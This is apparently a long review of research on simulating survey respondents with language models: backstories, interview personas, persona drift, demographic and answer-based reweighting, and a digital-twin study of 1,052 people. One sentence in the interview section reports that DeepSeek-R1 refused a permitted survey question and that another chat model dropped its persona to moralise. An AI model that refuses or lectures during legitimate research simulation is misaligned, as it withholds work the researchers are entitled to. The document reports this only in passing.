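Correlations between answers are harder to interpret when questions are asked in series, because a model that sees its earlier answers can stay consistent with them regardless of the backstory. Moon and colleagues noticed an extreme case in the small Llama-3-8B, which tended to repeat options it had already chosen. This raised its score on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a person's answers are, although its response distributions were far from the human ones.

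### How much comes from the base model

Moon and colleagues argue that writing a life story and answering questions as its narrator take the same ability. A model that can answer plausibly from half a story should also be able to write the other half. In Moon and colleagues' experience, instruction-tuned models fail at both. These models give short, evasive answers when asked about themselves, and as narrators they choose only what is positive and helpful. The researchers also found that the models' opinions were skewed towards particular groups, such as political liberals. The researchers add that every instruction-tuned model starts as a base model, so developers only have to keep the earlier version to make the method possible.

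The food survey results support using base models more strongly than they support adding stories. With the same profile prompts and no story, the base versions of Llama-3-70B and Mixtral had distances 39 to 51 per cent lower than the instruction-tuned versions. Adding a story to base Llama lowered the distance by only another 5 per cent.

Later research gives the argument some support. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites three studies in which models with assistant training gave similar output when prompted with different identities, and notes that much of the field still tests only such models. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, base models tended to match the distribution of people's answers more closely than instruction-tuned models on questions that divided people, but less closely on questions where people largely agreed.

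That pattern may arise because base models reproduce real disagreement, or because they scatter their answers on every question, which would look accurate wherever opinion is divided. Only reproducing real disagreement would help to simulate individuals.

### Older people and smaller groups

The stories fit some groups much better than others. On the food survey, with Llama and greedy matching, the distance was 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49, 0.242 for those aged 50 to 64 and 0.303 for those over 65. Most of the gap between the youngest and oldest groups remained after subtracting the human floor, which is higher for smaller samples. The distance above the floor was 0.123 for the youngest group and 0.201 for the oldest. The distance was also smaller for White respondents (0.233) than for all other racial groups combined (0.311).

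The stories still had a lower distance than either profile prompt in each of these groups. The improvement was 13 per cent for the youngest group but 5 per cent for the oldest, which needed it most. Moon and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models lean towards younger people's views, and to the small number of stories from minority groups, which makes close matches rare.

### Interviews instead of a single answer

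A single question produces a short story, and base models tend to drift off topic when they have to write more. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single question with a simulated interview of ten questions. The questions come from the American Voices Project, a collection of oral histories, and cover the narrator's life, turning points, friends, neighbourhood, politics, health and views on race and vaccination. The model answers each question with all earlier questions and answers in its context. The stories average about 2,500 tokens, and some reach 5,000, ten times the Anthology average.

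A second model, Gemini 2.0, checks every answer and rejects those that contain contradictions, computer code, other speakers or nonsense. It does not evaluate opinions. The base model generates a new answer to replace each rejected one, which allowed Kang and colleagues to produce about 40,000 stories without human inspection. The check can miss contradictions. In one of their printed examples, a songwriter born in India later refers to "white men like myself".

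Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated partisans would answer the way party members do or the way outsiders imagine they do, so they chose three studies in which Americans judge their own party and the other one. In the first, people rate both parties on traits such as honesty. In the second, they say whether each side would subvert democracy. In the third, they guess how warmly the other side feels towards each party, and usually exaggerate.

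They ran five base models on each study and measured Democrats and Republicans separately. The interviews gave a lower Wasserstein distance than Anthology stories in 25 of the 30 comparisons, and all five exceptions concerned Republicans. The interviews also did better on non-political topics. On Pew's AI survey, the distance for the base model Mistral-Small was 0.183 with the best profile prompt, 0.132 with Anthology stories and 0.094 with interviews. These numbers are not comparable with those of Moon and colleagues, who give a human floor of 0.081 for that survey. Another model in the same test scored well below that floor, at 0.019, so the two papers probably scaled the distance or chose the questions differently.

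What the interviews do to variety within groups becomes clearer from the effect sizes. Kang and colleagues report the gap between how Democrats and Republicans rate Democrats, both in steps of the scale and divided by the standard deviation within the parties. Dividing the first figure by the second recovers the standard deviation:

| | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation within the parties |
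|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-Small, question-and-answer profile | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Mistral-Small, Anthology story | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-Small, interview | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, interview with expert notes | 1.26 | 0.35 |

The last row shows a method that Park and colleagues designed for interviews with real people. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, first writes observations on the interview as a political scientist would, then reasons toward an answer. Here it worked from invented interviews. The gap between the parties was plausible, but answers within each party again varied too little, with less than half the human spread.

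When the base model was given a profile, by contrast, its answers varied more than people's and hardly depended on party. Simulated Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same ratings of Democrats, although real ones differ by more than a step and a half. The stories restored about 60 per cent of that gap. Since the answers already varied enough, the stories helped here by tying them to who the narrator is. With interviews, the two Qwen models in the test came within 5 per cent of the human spread, but their gap between the parties was less than half the real one.

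Some of the base model's spread may be noise. In the demographic survey, the same narrator can report different ages and incomes across the 40 repetitions, and a story that leaves its narrator's age open probably leaves many opinions open too. Checking this would require measuring the narrators' test-retest reliability. Bang and colleagues measured it and found it was low, but they used a version of Anthology rebuilt with instruction-tuned models.

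Kang and colleagues also tested which features of the interviews mattered, using Mistral-Small on the study of what partisans think the other side feels. Increasing the pool from 2,500 to 41,000 stories reduced the distance, as did lengthening the interview from one question to ten. Rejecting faulty answers reduced it by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. That fits the earlier result with random matching, where stories that didn't match their profiles made the results worse.

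The chat models they also tried tended to write about young professionals in or near the technology industry. When asked a survey question about closing voting stations in areas that favour the other party, DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer, and another chat model stopped answering as its narrator and said what was "fair and just".

### Anamnesis: the stories as a public tool

In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) turned these methods into an open-source website for researchers who do not program. It holds 34,907 of the interview stories. A user writes a questionnaire, chooses a target population and a language model, and gets charts of the answers that can be broken down by demographic group.

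The site offers two ways to select stories. One ranks them by how well they fit the target population and takes the best. The other fills a quota for each combination of traits, such as young women or older men, using one-to-one matching. To keep this fast enough for a web browser, the site considers only the 50 best candidates for each combination and limits the sample to 50 respondents.

Yu and colleagues repeated the three Pew surveys with the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model answered the survey once for each selected story, and the researchers matched stories to real respondents only afterwards, so the respondents' profiles could not influence the answers. With greedy matching, the distances were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, compared with 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180 for the better profile prompt. These reductions of 37, 37 and 23 per cent are far larger than those in the original Anthology test.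 The longer stories are a likely reason, although the model and the procedure also changed.

The correlations improved less consistently. Greedy matching reduced the correlation error in the first two surveys but raised it in the third, from 1.229 to 1.352. One-to-one matching reduced it in all three, but with slightly higher distances. The lowest error in the political survey was still 1.414, more than three times the human floor of 0.411.

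A second test used cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the funnier of two captions 20 times for each of 49 contests, given either life stories or short demographic descriptions. The share of votes for the caption that people had preferred was 59.8 per cent with the stories and 52.0 per cent with the descriptions. The majority vote matched people's preference in 59 per cent of contests with the stories and 51 per cent with the descriptions, but with only 49 contests the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The test measures agreement with a collective verdict, so it offers little evidence about differences between individuals.

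Yu and colleagues describe the site as a tool for testing questionnaires before recruiting people. They warn that simulated members of a group may still reflect outsiders' stereotypes, that all the stories are in English, and that the narrators do not change with current events, so they are unsuitable for tracking opinion over time.

### What the method costs

Anthology needs no training and no personal data beyond the demographic records used for matching. It does need a base model, and most models in common use are instruction-tuned. Researchers also have to adjust the sampling settings until the stories are varied but still coherent.

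Long stories increase the computation needed for every question. If each story is a 2,500-token interview, asking 2,537 respondents eight questions requires processing about 51 million tokens of story, unless the software can reuse a story it has already processed. Kang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight professional graphics cards. Moon and colleagues still expect this to cost orders of magnitude less than training a model or surveying people.

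Coverage is harder to buy. Kang and colleagues compared the narrators in both collections with the US population in 2021:

| Share of | US population | Anthology stories | Interview stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 18–29 | 17.8% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| People aged 50–64 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| People aged 65 or over | 22.7% | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| Women | 51.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| People with a high-school education | 37.9% | 14.8% | 21.9% |
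| Hispanic people | 15.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The interviews corrected the shortage of women and much of the shortage of people over 65, but Hispanic people and people in their fifties and early sixties were still underrepresented. Matching can use the scarce stories more often, but greedy matching then assigns the same story to several respondents, and one-to-one matching soon runs out of close matches. Moon and colleagues propose generating extra stories for small groups, because even a group with its correct share of the pool may have too few stories for close matches.

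## When a model invents the details: drift and reweighting

Moon and colleagues had a base model write life stories without describing the narrator to it. Researchers more often start from a profile and ask an instruction-tuned model to invent the remaining details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as the model invents more of these details. They generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate three US presidential elections and answers to several hundred survey questions.

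### Four amounts of invention

Researchers let models invent details because official statistics leave gaps. Census tables often give the distribution of each attribute separately, and combining them blindly can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance. The census also omits beliefs and tastes. Li and colleagues compared four types of persona:

| Type | Content | Source |
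|---|---|---|
| Census only | Age, sex, race and state | Census figures for how these attributes combine, no model |
| Objective | The above plus income, education, occupation, marital status and similar facts | A model, choosing mostly from fixed categories |
| Subjective | The above plus personality scores, quirks, lifestyle, religion and political views | A model, mostly in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free portrait of the person | A model, given only the census attributes |

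The simulations used 1,000 personas of each type per state. In the main example, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. The census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. As the model invented more detail, the simulated vote moved further left, until every state went Democratic. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the models' training data.

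Li and colleagues then had each model vote as the personas that the other models had written. They scored each combination's alignment as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real vote shares, but show the scores only in graphs without printed values. Their conclusion that the bias is universal is too strong, because they also report that another model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

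Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, reused some of these personas. GPT-4.1 picked the right 2024 winner in eight of nine states with census-only personas, but in only five with objective ones. The Democratic share was higher with the objective personas in all nine states. So details as plain as income and occupation can start the drift, before a model invents any opinions.

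A simulation can pick the right winner while severely flattening the differences among voters. Of the census-only California personas, 98.2 per cent voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump, while the real shares were 58.7 and 38.5 per cent. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83 per cent of Black voters.

The drift extended beyond elections. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions on subjects such as shopping, education and films. Personas with more invented content more often preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. No real answers exist for these questions, so the results show a shift but not necessarily an error. To compare personas' answers with real ones, Li and colleagues used the first 500 questions of OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions. The type of persona affected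 how closely the answers matched there too, and the effect was much larger on some of the 15 topics than on others.

More detail does not always make the totals worse. On a question about environmental priorities in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 68 per cent of surveyed Koreans chose one of the two options. The model chose it every time without a persona, 95 per cent of the time with demographics and 90 per cent with a full persona. But the differences between demographic groups remained wrong. With full personas, they ran in the same direction as in the survey in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

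### Why varied descriptions can give similar opinions

When a model completes a profile, it supplies its own idea of what such people are like. The vote of a group depends on how common each set of details $z$ is in that group, and on how people with those details vote:

$$P(\text{vote}\mid\text{profile})=\sum_z P(z\mid\text{profile})\,P(\text{vote}\mid\text{profile},z)$$

Suppose 55 per cent of a group are conservatives, who vote Republican 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are liberals, who do so 10 per cent of the time. The Republican share is $0.55\times0.9+0.45\times0.1=54$ per cent. If the model makes only 30 per cent of the personas conservative, the share falls to 34 per cent, even if every persona votes as a real person of that description would. Each added field that is related to politics is another place where the model can skew the group's makeup.

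Other details make the personas look different without affecting their answers. If one persona plays basketball and another plays the piano, but the model gives both a 70 per cent chance of voting Democratic, their votes can still differ by chance, as in Simulation B. The difference may reverse the next time the researcher asks.

The wording of the biographies supports the idea that the model draws on a narrow picture of people. Li and colleagues rated the biographies with TextBlob, a program that scores how positive and how subjective a text is. Both scores rose as the model invented more. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent in the descriptions of Floridians, while words for hardship were missing. Li and colleagues suggest that these cheerful biographies skew the answers, but they did not test this, for example by rewriting the same biographies in a neutral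 tone.

Instructions did not prevent the drift. The prompt for descriptive personas included a request for diverse perspectives and backgrounds, and the voting prompt included a warning against "overly politically correct views". Li and colleagues tried several versions of the voting prompt and saw no substantial difference. A request for diversity is also hard to satisfy when the model writes one persona at a time, without access to those it has already written.

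Real details can instead make a simulation more accurate. Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 33 facts about each of 100 Pew respondents and asked whether medical treatments are worth their costs, a question that divides Americans almost evenly. Accuracy rose from 59 to 75 per cent when they added 30 more facts about each person's health habits and beliefs. The added facts were true of the person, though some were close in subject to the question, which made the task easier.

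### The conflict with the life-story results

Moon et al. and Yu et al. found that invented life stories often matched survey totals *better* than bare profiles. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

One possible explanation is the kind of model used. Li and colleagues used assistant models to write the personas and to answer for them, while Moon and colleagues used base models for both tasks in their main tests. Kang and colleagues got a narrow range of narrators from chat models, which fits this explanation.

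The writing task also differed. Li and colleagues' models had to invent a person to fit a profile, so the group label could shape every detail, whereas Moon and colleagues mostly matched stories to profiles after the models had written them. But writing to fit a profile does not always distort the overall results, as Mixtral's stories in Moon and colleagues' AI survey showed.

The studies also measured different things, and an election exposes a political lean more than questions about food do. Some of the benefit of backstories may be noise. Bang and colleagues report that backstories weaken the excessive correlations between opinions by making answers more random, and that the improvement disappears when the same personas have to answer consistently.

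None of these studies separated the first two explanations. Doing so would require base and instruction-tuned models to each write personas with and without a profile, and the same model to then answer the same questions as each persona. Li and colleagues also did not measure the spread of answers within groups or ask the same personas twice. Their results show that invented details can shift a group's average, but not whether those details make its members more or less alike.

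### Correcting the demographics

One response is to accept a biased pool of personas and correct it afterwards. Pollsters do this when too few older people answer a survey, by counting each older respondent as more than one person. Each group's weight is its share of the real population divided by its share of the sample.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied this to Nemotron-Personas-Korea, one million invented Koreans that NVIDIA released in April 2026. People aged 70 and over made up 15.17 per cent of the personas but 16.30 per cent of registered adults that month, so weighting by age alone would give each of them a weight of $16.30/15.17=1.07$. People aged 19 to 29 were overrepresented and would each get a weight of 0.94.

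Song and Hong tested two ways of weighting by sex, age group and province together. Cell poststratification gives each of the 204 combinations its own weight, which makes the dataset match the official figures exactly. Raking uses only the separate totals for sex, age and province. It adjusts the weights to each in turn until all three match, but small errors in the combinations remain. Before weighting, the share of any subgroup defined by these attributes was wrong by at most 1.81 percentage points. Raking reduced this limit to 0.73 points. The cell weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24, so no persona counted for much more than another.

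The size of the error depends on the official figures used. The same dataset was off by at most 0.56 points when compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Song and Hong therefore advise users to repeat the correction with current statistics for the population they want to represent. The correction takes little effort because it needs only public tables and no personal data.

But demographic weights cannot fix flattening, because everyone in a cell receives the same weight, which leaves the spread of answers within that cell unchanged. They also would not have stopped the leftward drift in Li and colleagues' simulated elections, where the personas already had realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state. Song and Hong likewise warn that correct demographics do not make the answers correct.

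Weighting also does not correct attributes left out of the calculation. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined the same Korean dataset, whose documentation states that sex, education and field of study affect occupation independently. The share of graduates working in plant and machine operation differs between engineering and humanities by 14.84 percentage points in reality, but by 1.00 point in the dataset. Women were also two to three times as common in the dataset's male-dominated occupations as they are in reality. Weighting by age, sex and province would leave an engineering graduate's occupation nearly as unrelated to field of study as before.

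### Weighting personas by their answers

A more ambitious correction compares how personas answer with how people answer. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) began with about 136 million posts from Reddit, Twitter and blogs in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*. They used Llama 3.3 to clean the texts and write a summary of up to 100 words for each author with at least six usable posts. After another model had removed poor summaries, about 160,000 personas remained. Using real posts can limit how much the model invents, and *Synthia* (2025) reports less systematic bias from such personas than from wholly synthetic ones. They can still represent the wrong population, which is the main reason that personas from unrelated data rarely do better than demographics alone in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026).

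To correct the mix, Hu and colleagues had a model answer a 50-item personality test as each persona. The test covers the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and emotional stability, and more than a million people had taken it online. If $x_i$ is the set of answers for persona $i$, its importance weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\text{density of real people at }x_i}{\text{density of personas at }x_i}$$

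Density here means how common answers close to $x_i$ are. An invented example with a single trait and a pool of 1,000 personas shows how the weights work:

| | Reserved | In between | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real people | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of the pool | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weight | 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

Standard importance sampling draws personas with probability proportional to their weights. Reserved personas then make up $10\%\times3=30\%$ of the draws, as they should. In a sample of 1,000, each of the 100 reserved personas appears three times on average.

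Hu and colleagues use the weights more cautiously. They rank the personas by weight and discard the lowest 30 per cent. In the example, this removes 300 of the 600 outgoing personas and leaves shares of 14, 43 and 43 per cent, which are better but still wrong. They then use optimal transport to pair the remaining personas with real people's answers so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. If persona $i$ lies at an average distance $\bar{c}_i$ from the answers it is paired with, its chance of selection is proportional to $e^{-\bar{c}_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly distance counts. They draw 5,000 personas this way.

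The following table averages four measures of distance from the human answers. Lower is better.

| | Personality test used for the weights | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing persona set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Hu and colleagues' pool, uncorrected | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| The same pool, corrected | 0.186 | 0.226 |

The correction cut the error by 29 per cent on the test that supplied the weights, but by only 5 per cent on the other questionnaires, which measured grit, attention to future consequences and traits associated with firstborn children. On those questionnaires, most of the advantage over existing personas came from the pool itself.

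The correction improved correlations even less. Across the four questionnaires, the average error in the correlation between two traits fell from 0.379 to 0.365, which is still large given that correlations run from −1 to 1. Personas invented by GPT-4o did far worse, with an average error of 1.07. The measure compares patterns across a population, although Hu and colleagues call it "individual-level consistency". They did not compare a persona's answers with those of the author behind it, so the results do not show that the simulated differences belong to real individuals.

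Weighting by answers corrected personality results better than a demographic method did. With one model, the average Wasserstein distance on the personality test fell from 0.222 for the uncorrected pool to 0.206 with an earlier system's raking procedure, which balances demographic categories, and to 0.162 with Hu and colleagues' procedure. Their method had an advantage in this comparison because they had fitted it to that test.

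The procedure needs much more than demographic weighting does: large collections of personal posts, several rounds of model processing and a reference survey of individual answers. Privacy is also a concern, since a summary of someone's posts can identify them. An automated check flagged names or other identifying details in 0.7 per cent of the personas, and a model replaced them with invented ones.

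### People missing from the pool

Reweighting cannot add a kind of person that the pool lacks, or variety within a kind. If the example pool contained only one reserved persona, that persona would get a weight of 300 and fill about 300 of the 1,000 places. The totals would be right, but the reserved people would all be copies of one another, so the group would be flattened again.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people with little online presence are scarce in both their pool and their reference survey, whose respondents are English-speaking volunteers. Their filter against harmful content may also have removed accounts of adversity and social tension, the kind that Li and colleagues found missing from invented biographies.

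To simulate a particular group, Hu and colleagues retrieve the personas that fit it best and have a model rewrite them. One rewrite turned a young woman in Canada with an early work schedule into a 16-year-old Californian on her school's track team. On a health survey of American teenagers, the method reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.442 to 0.290. On the World Values Survey, the reductions were only 2 to 7 per cent.

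The rewriting lets the model invent details again, and the printed instructions specify typical people. The German persona must have "typical views" on family life and social welfare, and the American one "mainstream perspectives" on national identity. If every simulated German is given typical views, the rewriting will remove some of the variety in the original posts. Human reviewers found possible stereotyping or lost traits in 9 of 210 rewritten personas, but checking personas one by one cannot show whether the whole set has become too similar.

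In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri and Cross (2026) argue for covering the whole range of possible people, including rare ones, instead of matching how common each kind is. They use a language model to repeatedly improve a program that writes sets of personas, scoring each set on its diversity. They report that the resulting sets also came closer to real trait distributions than personas designed to match human statistics. If a pool includes rare people, reweighting can at least adjust their share, but a rare persona that a model invented may still hold opinions that no such person has.

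## Interviews and surveys from 1,052 real people

When a simulation is based on a real person's details, researchers can ask both the same questions and compare the answers one by one, which is impossible when the biography is invented. Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults. They interviewed each person for about two hours, had them complete surveys and experiments, and built a digital twin of each, which is a simulated respondent based on one real person's data.

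The study first appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with GPT-4o answering for the participants. Its best-known result was a normalized accuracy of 85 per cent, which *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025) repeated for policymakers. The revised paper removes questions that made the test too easy and rebuilds every simulation with Claude Opus 5.5. Its results replace the old figure.

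### Two hours with an AI interviewer

The interview follows a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, the oral-history collection that also supplied the questions for Kang and colleagues' invented narrators. Park and colleagues chose a script written by outsiders so that they could not tailor it to the test. Participants first tell their life story, then answer questions about family, neighbourhood, work, health, the police, race, religion, money and hopes for the future.

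One program reads the questions aloud, and another transcribes the replies. After each reply, GPT-4o decides whether to ask a follow-up question or move on, within a time limit the researchers set for each topic. The model works from running notes on the person and the latest part of the conversation, because models of that generation handled very long transcripts poorly. If someone mentions growing up in New Hampshire and enjoying nature there, it might ask about their favourite trails. The average interview contained 82 follow-ups, and the average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

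In pilot tests, transcripts from the AI interviewer predicted survey answers as well as transcripts from trained human interviewers did. That comparison used only 35 interviews, 10 of them conducted by humans.

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS) and a 44-item test of the Big Five personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

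A recruitment firm tried to fill quotas for age, sex, race, region, education and party, but missed some of them. Only 2.3 per cent of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent, and Democrats were overrepresented. By the firm's count, about 28 per cent of those who finished the first round did not complete the second.

### Five inputs and the overlap problem

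Opus 5.5 answered for every participant five times, each time with different information:

- **Profile:** political ideology, party, race, sex and age.
- **Self-description:** a short paragraph that the participant wrote, as if to a stranger.
- **Survey:** the participant's answers to the other GSS and personality questions.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
- **Combined:** the transcript and the survey answers.

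Each prompt contains up to four questions and an instruction to answer exactly as the participant would. Longer reasoning did not change accuracy in a trial with 64 participants.

A test like this is fair only if the input does not already contain the answers. For example, the interview script and the GSS both ask whether the person's mother worked for pay while the person was growing up. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare all 54,694 pairings of a GSS question with an interview question, checked the results by hand, and removed 27 overlapping GSS questions, which left 150. Keeping those 27 would have raised the interview's accuracy by 2.9 points. For the survey input, they withheld the answers the model had to predict and, in the personality test, all answers on the same trait.

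This leaves related questions in the input, so a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage is still given that person's view of sex between teenagers. That information is legitimate, but it makes the GSS an easier test for the survey input than a questionnaire on a new subject would be.

### Accuracy for individuals

The table shows how often the simulation chose the person's actual answer to a GSS question. The last column shows the share of the accuracy gap between the profile and the retest that each input closes. For an accuracy of $A$, this share is $(A-60.4)/(79.5-60.4)$.

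| | GSS accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | −6% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | −4% |
| Profile | 60.4% | 0 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 47% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Combined | 72.8% | 65% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The profile improves accuracy by about one point over giving everybody the same answer, and the self-description improves it by less than half a point. People who describe themselves to a stranger mention their hobbies and how much they love their family, which apparently does little to predict how they will answer a social survey. Interviews and surveys improve accuracy much more. Combining them adds another three points, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

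The combined input's normalized accuracy is 0.92, but always predicting the most common answer already scores 0.75, so the share of the gap closed is more informative.

Part of the gain may not reflect lasting differences between people. Someone in a bad mood on the day of the survey may give gloomier answers throughout, and a model that sees some of these answers can predict the others. Park and colleagues also scored the same simulations against answers from the retest two weeks later. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the combined input, 1.6 for the survey and 0.9 for the interview, but hardly at all for the profile. The interview kept 91 per cent of its advantage over the profile, compared with 83 per cent for the survey and 84 per cent for the combined input. So most of what these inputs add does reflect lasting differences, and the interview compares slightly better with the other two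 than in the headline figures.

### Facts are easier than opinions

In Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality*, Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says that a two-hour interview does not capture a whole person but seems to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes. The results by subject suggest that attitudes are where interviews help least:

| GSS questions about | Profile | Interview | Survey | Combined | Retest |
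|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Health, happiness, class and religious identity | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

The interview closes about three quarters of the gap for facts and behaviour but only about a third for political attitudes. Someone who says "I've been on disability for about 17 years" has effectively answered whether they have a supervisor at work. Few people mention their view of the death penalty, so the model has to infer it from remarks such as being "very liberal".

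Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 search 200 interview transcripts for the answer to every GSS question, to measure how often the interview already contained it. Opus found the answer stated for 10.5 per cent of the questions and implied for another 31 per cent. Answers were stated or implied for 70 per cent of questions about facts and behaviour, but for about a quarter of those about attitudes. The simulation still beat the profile by 5 points on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, and the researchers cannot yet explain how.

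Most of the benefit comes from the content of the interviews rather than their wording. When a model condensed each transcript into bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Removing a random 80 per cent of the questions and replies from each full transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1 per cent, which keeps about three quarters of the advantage over the profile. A shorter interview might therefore be enough, but nobody in this study was given one, and a 25-minute interview would produce different replies.

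Richer input also evens out accuracy between some groups. With profiles, the simulations were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. The combined input cut this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answer. The effect on racial groups is less clear. In the revised analysis, the accuracy gap between them was larger with interviews (3.6 points) than with profiles (1.8), although lead researcher Joon Sung Park says in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models resort less often to generalizations about race. The 3.6-point gap was about the size of the gap in people's own consistency, so interviews may just let the model predict more consistent people better.

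### Personality and economic games

Park and colleagues correlated each simulation's Big Five trait scores with those of the person it copies. The average correlation was 0.73 for simulations based on the profile, 0.75 for the self-description, 0.82 for the survey, 0.83 for the interview, and 0.86 for the survey and interview together. The retest correlation was 0.95.

These correlations overstate how well the simulations capture individuals, because they compare traits within one person. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation that gives everybody the typical pattern will already correlate well. The average error is a better measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, the profile was off by 0.65 points, the same as giving everyone the sample average. The combined input was off by 0.47 and the retest by 0.30, so the combined input closed about half the gap between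 the profile and the retest.

In the economic games, they closed none of it. Participants decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger, how much money to entrust to another player, how much to return, how much to pay into a common pot, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. With all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were:

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Profile | 0.27 |
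| Self-description | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Survey | 0.29 |
| Combined | 0.29 |
| Sample average for everybody | 0.28 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.21 |

A simulation therefore predicted a person's choices no better than the sample average did. Within a single game, the interview simulations' choices correlated only 0.11 with people's, against 0.44 for the retest. One reason is that the interviews contain little about the subject. Opus 5.5 found any basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Park and colleagues also suspect that people's stated values do not reveal how they behave when money or reputation is at stake, and suggest adding records of actual behaviour.

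### Eight distortions of the sample

To judge the simulated people as a sample, Park and colleagues took eight faults reported in earlier studies and measured each one for both the profile and the combined input.

| Measure | Profile | Combined | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias: error in a question's average answer, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression: standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
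| Wasserstein distance, in steps of the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint: average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension: how much of the variation the first principal component explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting: average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
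| Effect-size inflation: simulated effect divided by the human effect, median of five experiments | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality: how much closer choices in the games are to the most profitable ones | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The first principal component is the dimension that explains the most variation across all questions. With the profile, it explains 43 per cent, so much of the difference between simulated people is their position on that one dimension.

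The last column is calculated in the same way as the share of the accuracy gap. For variance compression, it is $(0.87-0.70)/(1-0.70)=57$ per cent. Some other rows differ slightly from what the rounded figures give. The median of the eight shares is 53.5 per cent. The median was 42 per cent with the interview alone and 40 per cent with the survey alone.

Of the five inputs, the self-descriptions had the weakest correlations between questions, but also the narrowest spread (0.56) and the lowest accuracy. Park and colleagues attributed the weak correlations to noise, the same loophole that Bang and colleagues warned about.

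#### Do the groups become more varied?

The measure of variance compression covers the whole sample, so it mixes differences within groups with differences between them. Combining it with ideological sorting gives a rough idea of the variety among people of the same ideology. If an attitude correlates $r$ with ideology, then ideology explains about $r^2$ of its variance, and the variance left over, relative to the total human variance, is

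$$(\text{relative standard deviation})^2\times(1-r^2)$$

This comes to 0.93 for people, 0.33 for the profile and 0.65 for the combined input. Simulated people of the same ideology have about a third of the human variance when the model is given only a profile, and about 70 per cent when it is given real accounts. The estimate is crude because it treats averages over somewhat different sets of questions as if they described one typical question, but the improvement is large.

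The simulated people are too consistent, which is the opposite of Simulation B's fault. When Park and colleagues ran the combined simulations of 200 participants twice, 95 per cent of the GSS answers were the same both times, but the participants themselves repeated only 80 per cent of theirs.

The simulated answers' standard deviation is 0.87 times the human one, so they have 76 per cent of the human variance, nearly all of it stable. People's own retest correlation on questions with ordered answers is 0.76, so roughly 76 per cent of their variance is stable too. Much of the missing spread may therefore be ordinary human inconsistency rather than differences between people. But the simulations can have the right amount of stable variation and still assign it to the wrong people. On the same questions, their answers correlate only 0.64 with the real ones.

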